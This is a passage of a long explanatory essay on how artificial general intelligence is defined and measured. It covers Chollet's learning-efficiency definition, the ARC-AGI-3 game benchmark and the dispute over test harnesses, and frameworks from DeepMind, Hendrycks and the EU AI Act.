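Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system meets this goal if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which they think avoids an endless list of tests and does not require one system to be good at everything at once. They expect such systems to learn from unlabelled data and plan with models of the world, but they do not insist on a particular design.

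Most people, including Hassabis, who stresses the brain's potential to learn almost anything, would call a system general if it could learn to beat people at anything they do. To that extent, the dispute is about what to call an ability that both sides consider important. Goldfeder and colleagues' stronger point is that we should judge a system by what it can learn as well as by what it can already do. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun has since made the same point by paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget, saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

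But changing the name still leaves a range of tasks to choose. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", a term they leave undefined. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and protein design in 100 hours, while another takes 10 hours for each. If the two tasks matter equally, the second system learns faster, averaging 10 hours against 50.5. If bookkeeping accounts for 99% of the work, the first system learns faster, averaging about two hours.

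The starting point matters too, because a system that has already practised something very like bookkeeping may learn it in an hour without being good at learning. The computer scientist François Chollet, whose definition Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, adjusts for what a system already knows and has practised.

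## Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they want by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

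The extreme case is a program that stores a good response to every situation it has seen and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited recordings of gameplay, it could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing that helped with a different game. Skill is better evidence of general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would have let her learn many other things.

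Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He claims that this definition gives researchers something useful to aim at and measure, not that it is the only true one.

### Two learners with the same skill

The definition depends on four quantities:

- The scope is the range of tasks that count, with a weight for how much we value skill at each.
- Priors are what the system contains about a task before it starts, as a share of the shortest program that does the task well enough.
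- Experience is the relevant information that the system then receives about the task, counting only what is still new to it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest program that the system cannot get from its priors or from the simplest rule that worked in training.

As an example of the last of these, suppose a learner sees that −0.75 belongs to the class "no" and 0.15 to the class "yes". The simplest rule is "yes if the number is above zero". If the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "yes", that rule fails, but a learner that kept both examples and copied the class of the nearer one would succeed.

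Each task then contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence. Chollet multiplies this by the task's weight and averages over the scope. He also reduces the score of systems that reach the required skill only some of the time.

He compares a fast learner, which absorbs what it needs from the first ten lessons of a course, with a slow one that needs 90 more. Suppose the first ten lessons each contain 4% of the solution, the course then repeats them nine times, and the slow learner absorbs each lesson only on the tenth hearing. Both learners start with 10% of the solution, get 40% from the course, and have to work out the remaining 50% themselves. A third system needs no lessons because its developers wrote in the whole solution.

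| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution (skill = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Preprogrammed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three end up equally skilled, so a test of skill could not be used to distinguish them. The fast learner would lose nothing by taking the other 90 lessons, since they contain nothing new to it.

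The numbers here are invented. Nobody could calculate the real ones, because the definition relies on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Any practical test therefore needs a substitute for those lengths.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

In Chollet's view, if developers programmed solutions to ten thousand tasks into a system, none of those solutions would count toward its generality. The system might be extremely useful, but it would be no more general than one with a single preprogrammed skill, because it could not do a task its developers hadn't already solved. Chollet credits the intelligence to the programmers, as Block did with his conversation machine.

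He makes a similar complaint about tests that try to measure generality by including more tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare for each one, and the test still measures a collection of skills. The tasks have to be new to the developers as well as to the system.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is handling new examples of a known task, such as unfamiliar photographs of cats. Broad generalisation is handling unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks, as a robot would need to do to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks in unfamiliar domains. He uses "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people deal with.

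That range has limits. People find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that generality is always relative to a scope and comes in degrees.

His definition gives little credit for knowledge that a system already has. Yet someone who had learned a great deal and then lost the ability to learn would still act well in thousands of situations. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. The case for including learning in generality is stronger, because new situations keep arising, and a system that cannot learn will eventually meet one that its existing skills don't cover.

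### Games without instructions

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. To give people and machines similar priors, the puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, space and number, which children usually have by age four.

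*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winning program in a 2020 competition scored about 20%. Scores rose sharply in late 2024, when language models began to reason at length before answering. A harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, launched it in March 2026 and described it in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and knows which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. In one game, the player can turn a container and dip it in paint, and must discover that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. The first level of each game is easy, and later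 levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

Each game has at most seven types of action: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The designers kept the controls simple so that all the difficulty would lie in understanding the game. A system can therefore show a great deal of learning ability with only seven types of action, and having more types would not change its score.

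The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs needed. They rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

For a human baseline, the foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* emphasises that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. Individuals often failed, and on the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

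The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score for the level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to the system's own number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the scoring limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Only actions in the game count, so the time a system spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

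The score uses actions to stand in for the experience in Chollet's definition, but it does not measure priors. The foundation instead tries to keep priors equal by designing games that require only basic knowledge and by keeping 110 of the 135 games private. It has released a program that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves, a clear example of skill that comes from stored answers rather than learning.

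### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models, and the others scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models often noticed what an action did but could not turn the observation into a general rule. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves how to turn the container and how to dip it, but never combined the two to copy the pattern. In another game, it passed the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck.

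The scores then rose very quickly, but they did not all come from the same harness, the software that connects a model to a game and determines how much of its own past the model can use.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
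| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not specified |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not specified |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one figure per release without naming the harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result may come from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter. The scores for Fable and Gemini are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they also came from the Standard harness.

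### What the harness should remember

The dispute over harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

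OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unfair to Opus because official scores come from the harder private games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the private ones.

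Earlier tests gave the foundation a good reason to want a plain harness. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as a measure of the human intelligence that went into the harness.

Keeping a model's reasoning is different because it adds no knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet, in his reply to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every user, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

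When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

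Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that these scores came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. It also cites Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticise companies for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter fell between 96.7% and 99.9% at six levels of reasoning effort, so that practice cannot explain much of its result, and the choice of harness mattered far more.

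The Standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, but the Provider Adapter is more suitable for measuring how efficiently a system learns, because learning requires remembering what one has worked out. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes would also do worse. The 99.9% is therefore a score for the model and its memory together, just as a person's score includes the use of her working memory.

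Even the lower score is high by human standards. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and Astra scored 62.7% on harder ones.

### How Astra played

Astra turned its observations into compact rules, which the models in the spring had failed to do. In one game it used its own shorthand to record the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, the points on the screen that controlled them, and an ordered plan for extending one and retracting another. In another it tracked the turn number, the player's position, which way the player was facing, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely. An agent that can reach many distant goals must have some model of its environment, and Astra wrote down part of its model where people could read it.

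In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a way to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize credits the results to the model and the tools together.

Without the code tools, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. The best models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after the systems could win.

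Astra's best run cost about $340 per game across the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Chollet treats efficiency in computing, time and energy as separate from efficiency in learning from experience, so Astra's higher cost doesn't count against it under his main definition. The cost would still matter to anyone choosing between Astra and a person for a job.

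### Practising for the format

A high score could also come from training on many similar games. Developers can have a model invent and solve tasks in the style of a test, then train it on the correct solutions. After millions of such tasks, a supposedly new one may closely resemble something the model has already practised. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with the earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not.

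The earlier ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, its reasoning still referred to the right colours. The model had evidently seen such puzzles during training.

There is no equally direct evidence for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible cause of Opus 5's improvement, which Anthropic has not explained. Systems designed for the format can do well. According to Faisal, the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. The competition has its own private games and rules, so that score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, but it shows that a system can score highly without being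 able to write essays or file expense claims.

Success in one test format does not necessarily carry over to another. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The three tests supposedly measure the same ability to deal with novelty, so much of the first two scores must come from something narrower.

In Chollet's terms, practice on similar games increases a system's priors, so the same score indicates less intelligence. But practice cannot fully explain a perfect score. Most mechanics in the private games do not appear in the public ones, so even a player who has practised on thousands of other games must discover the rules of each new one. Astra did so in fewer actions than most of the people who succeeded, and they too had played other games before.

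The results are therefore strong evidence of what Chollet called broad generalisation, across turn-based games on a grid. They are weaker evidence of extreme generalisation because, unlike a new job, a friendship or a research project, the games have fixed rules, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but was "not claiming that it is AGI", though others were claiming this at the time. By AGI it means a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

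The foundation plans further tests, possibly of open-ended innovation and of systems that improve themselves. Its stated aim was always to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and a test loses some of its value once developers know its format, so the foundation has reasons to move the target when a model succeeds.

Robots provide a very different test. In the month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, it could not use a simulated humanoid robot to load a washing machine, even after practising. ARC-AGI-3's games are designed to exclude physical difficulties such as grasping, but grasping is also a skill that people can learn.

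## Breadth measured against human abilities

Whether a system that can't load a washing machine falls short of human generality depends on which human abilities count. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", and at least two of those need a body. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. If she is right, definitions left out physical action because robots were bad at it, not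 because anyone had shown that it was irrelevant to generality.

Ideas about human intelligence change too. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova says that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet, but people now put more value on reasoning about new problems. A definition based on human abilities therefore has to specify which abilities count and which people to compare the machine with.

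### Breadth and performance as separate scales

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) classified AI systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

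| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small online jobs for a program |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
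| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. If two systems were otherwise equal, the one that could also load a washing machine would be more general, but both could be AGI.

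To reach a level, a system must perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. If there were 100 such tasks, a system that matched the median skilled adult on 51 of them, including the learning tasks, would be a "Competent AGI" even if it was useless at the other 49. So would a system that matched the median on 99. Scientific American points out that Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say how many separate a narrow system from a general one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with making it harder to shift a single threshold, but notes that no fixed procedure exists for revising the levels or choosing the tests.

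The comparison with skilled adults also makes the standard higher than it looks. It includes only people with the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, observes that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than people chosen at random, which makes this a sensible comparison for anyone interested in replacing workers. But no individual could match the median specialist at most skilled tasks, so by this standard a single person would not have competent general intelligence, although a large, well-staffed organisation might. Newell and Simon left open whether "human action" meant the actions of one person or of everyone, and the levels in effect use the second meaning.

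In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide breadth more finely, into five levels of generality. An agent at the first level has mastered one task. At the second it has mastered a set of closely related tasks, and at the third it works in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities. The fourth level covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separately score an agent's "efficacy", which depends on how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people.

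| System | Generality (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

A system can be general on these scales even if it has few types of action. ChatGPT-3.5 only produced text, yet it is more general than a self-driving car, which can kill someone. Claude's tools gave it more ways to act, which raised its efficacy but not its generality.

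That separation is clean partly because the levels are coarse. The third level includes everything from a handful of domains to nearly half of them, so a system could become much broader without leaving it. Tools can also add tasks as well as power. A chatbot can explain how to claim travel expenses, but only a system that can open the email account and fill in the form can complete the claim. If generality is the range of tasks a system completes, its ability to act affects its generality.

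### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether such a system needs a body depends on how much of that work is physical. If physical work, such as nursing, driving and building, made up 40% of all paid work by value, a system that could do none of it would still qualify if it outperformed people at 85% of the rest, since 0.85 × 60% is 51%. If physical work made up 55%, the same system could not qualify. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to require robots, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021.

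The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines take them over, as they did with calculating tables of logarithms. The charter doesn't specify whether work still counts as valuable after automation has made it cheap.

Morris and colleagues add that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that a system may be able to do a job without being allowed to. A law against AI doctors, for example, would reduce a system's earnings without reducing its abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object to economic definitions because narrow products can be very valuable. They note that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

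### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on a century of test results to group human mental abilities. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points, and adapted tests designed for people.

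| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of long-term storage include remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday and applying a formatting rule it learned earlier in the week. The tests of retrieval cover how readily a system produces ideas, such as uses for a pencil, and whether it invents facts, such as details of a South African campaign that Napoleon never fought.

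These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback. The best models of late 2026 do something close to this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a current model would probably score higher, at least on reasoning.

The total score can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on each of the ten. The first system might do excellent work all day and remember none of it the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this and recommend reporting all ten scores.

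Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to correct the total instead. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this, and a harmonic mean allows less still. Fourati averaged over a continuous range of such means, from the ordinary to the harmonic. GPT-4's total fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% to 24%, though the 58% comes from a slightly different version of its scores.

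The exact figures depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, it would have been about 39%. Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, between about 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%, but many other formulas would also have produced a number near that range.

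How much a gap should lower the score depends on what the system has to do, so no single formula can be right for every task. Poor long-term storage hardly matters in a task that takes an hour, but it could ruin a project that takes a month.

The choice of abilities matters as much as how they are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". Yet visual and auditory processing make up 20 points, and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound add another 8. A system that could only read and write could therefore score at most about 72%, even if it could plan in any domain. A blind person would lose most of the 14 points for visual processing and visual memory, but nobody would call her narrow for that reason.

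Models can work around some weaknesses. One with poor long-term storage can reread a long record of its past work, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails once a task has built up weeks of context. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts may be impossible to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent in a better harness.

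Burnell and colleagues wrote this framework at DeepMind as a successor to the levels. It has ten faculties of its own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Types of action count as part of one faculty, "generation", which is the ability to produce outputs such as speech, text, movements and computer commands. A system's result is a profile showing the percentage of a sample of adults it outperforms on each faculty, with no overall average. The sample should be representative of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, so the comparison is with ordinary people instead of specialists.

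One possible milestone is to score above the human median on all ten faculties, which would be harder than matching a typical person. Half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so at least half would fail the test. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The true share depends on how strongly the faculties correlate in people.

### Language as a legal sign of generality

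Regulators need a definition they can apply without first giving every model psychological tests. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't mention people or set a number of tasks.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need about three years to do that much training, and a thousand such chips would need 28 hours.

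Language is a reasonable but imperfect sign of breadth. Text can serve medicine, law and engineering, but the type of output shows only what a model can express, not the range of tasks it can do. A program that transcribes speech produces text but does a single job. A system that could learn to operate any machine in a factory might never produce a sentence.

Training compute has similar faults. Developers can use a large amount of it to train a model that only plays chess. As training methods improve, they can also achieve the same breadth with less compute, so a growing number of general models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission anticipated some of these problems and allowed exceptions. A model above the threshold does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually general. The two signs are therefore reasonable for choosing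 which models to examine first, but deciding difficult cases still requires looking at the range of tasks a model can perform.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the post also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. TechSpot notes that Huang had said this about AGI before and suspects that he was trying to sell chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

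The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, made the same complaint about both men. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the years. The results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the tests. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the paper could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

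Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society pointed out that abilities shown by several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

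This matters most when a definition counts tasks. Suppose one model can do the first six tasks on a list of ten and another can do the last six. Neither passes a test that requires eight, though together they cover all ten. Like Drexler's services, they form a single general system only if something connects them. OpenAI as a company may well have such a system, with its employees doing some of the coordination, but a customer who buys access to Astra does not.

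Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had proposed a list of exactly this kind in a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks are to:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
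- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Three of these tasks are prize-level achievements that only a handful of people ever accomplish, and a system that did the other seven would still fail without at least one of them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. None of the tasks is physical, though an earlier list of five that Marcus proposed in 2022 included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

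Demis Hassabis has suggested an even harder test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be remarkable evidence of originality but little evidence of breadth, because a system might pass while knowing nothing outside physics, and nearly everyone alive would fail despite knowing about many other things.

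Others set a much lower standard. In a *Nature* commentary in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that language models had already reached human-level general intelligence. They required competence across many domains, with reasonable depth in each, but not a human-like design. They also did not require perfection or a body, because people can be intelligent without being perfect and can remain intelligent after losing almost all ability to move.

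Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that the models of the time were already AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas explains that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language makes a much broader range of abilities possible. Morris and colleagues replied to the 2023 claim by saying that breadth is not enough if a system's answers are unreliable.

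Some of the AI researchers Musser interviewed are also unconvinced by the newer models. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact, would have read much less than a person and would still learn better. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. However, a system that could do everything a leading AI researcher can do, and do it faster, would easily qualify as AGI under most definitions based on human abilities. Goertzel's objection makes sense only if AGI requires something more, or if he has tried Astra on only some of the things he can do.

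### Which disagreements evidence could settle

One way to separate the disputes is to imagine that everyone has seen the same complete results for Astra. If two people would still disagree about whether it is AGI, they disagree about the definition.

Agreement on test scores would not settle Bach's objection. Everyone accepts that language models read far more than any person, but they disagree about whether being general includes learning from less. People can likewise agree on how a model does on the prize-level tasks in Marcus and Brundage's list and disagree about whether being general requires them. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, including one that requires an AI to surpass the smartest people at every cognitive skill. Someone who holds that view and someone who agrees with Chen can accept every test score and reach opposite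 conclusions about whether a system is general. Forrester found that Astra met its own earlier definition of AGI, but a reader who uses another definition can accept the same scores and disagree.

Agüera y Arcas's claim about language is different, because researchers can test whether a model that has mastered text learns other things more easily. The link is weak in people, since patients who lose their language after brain damage can often still do mathematics and play chess. Other factual questions are whether Astra can remember and use what it learned three weeks ago, and whether it could have found the Navier–Stokes proof without the stronger model.

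The washing machine shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose a system does every kind of desk work as well as skilled people but cannot control a body at all. Nobody disputes what it can do, yet the verdicts differ:

| Standard | Is the system general? |
|---|---|
| Minsky's prediction | No, because it can't grease a car |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, though a body would make it more general |
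| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, but with less efficacy than if it also had a body |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if most paid work, by value, is desk work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, if it has all ten abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Possibly, with a weakness in "generation" |

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, no one test could sample everything people do. But failing one test can be enough to show that a system is not AGI. For example, if Astra could not retain what it learned from one week to the next, it would fall short of a well-educated adult in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues intended, whatever it scored on the other nine abilities.

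## Correlation between abilities

The ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI come from a theory of human intelligence that places a general factor above them. Psychologists call this factor general because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In this sense, "general" describes how scores vary across a group of people, not how many things any one of them can do. Yudkowsky's argument from the difference between people and chimpanzees does not depend on this sense of the word.

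### Spearman's factor

*"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) reported that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together, and a negative correlation means that people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between mental tests in humans as about 0.45 to 0.50.

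Factor analysis summarises such correlations by giving each test a loading, which is its correlation with an unobserved factor. If one factor were the only thing two tests had in common, their correlation would be the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a spatial test with a loading of 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.48. The factor would account for 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 64%, of the variance in the first test and 36% in the second, an average of 50%. In human data, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

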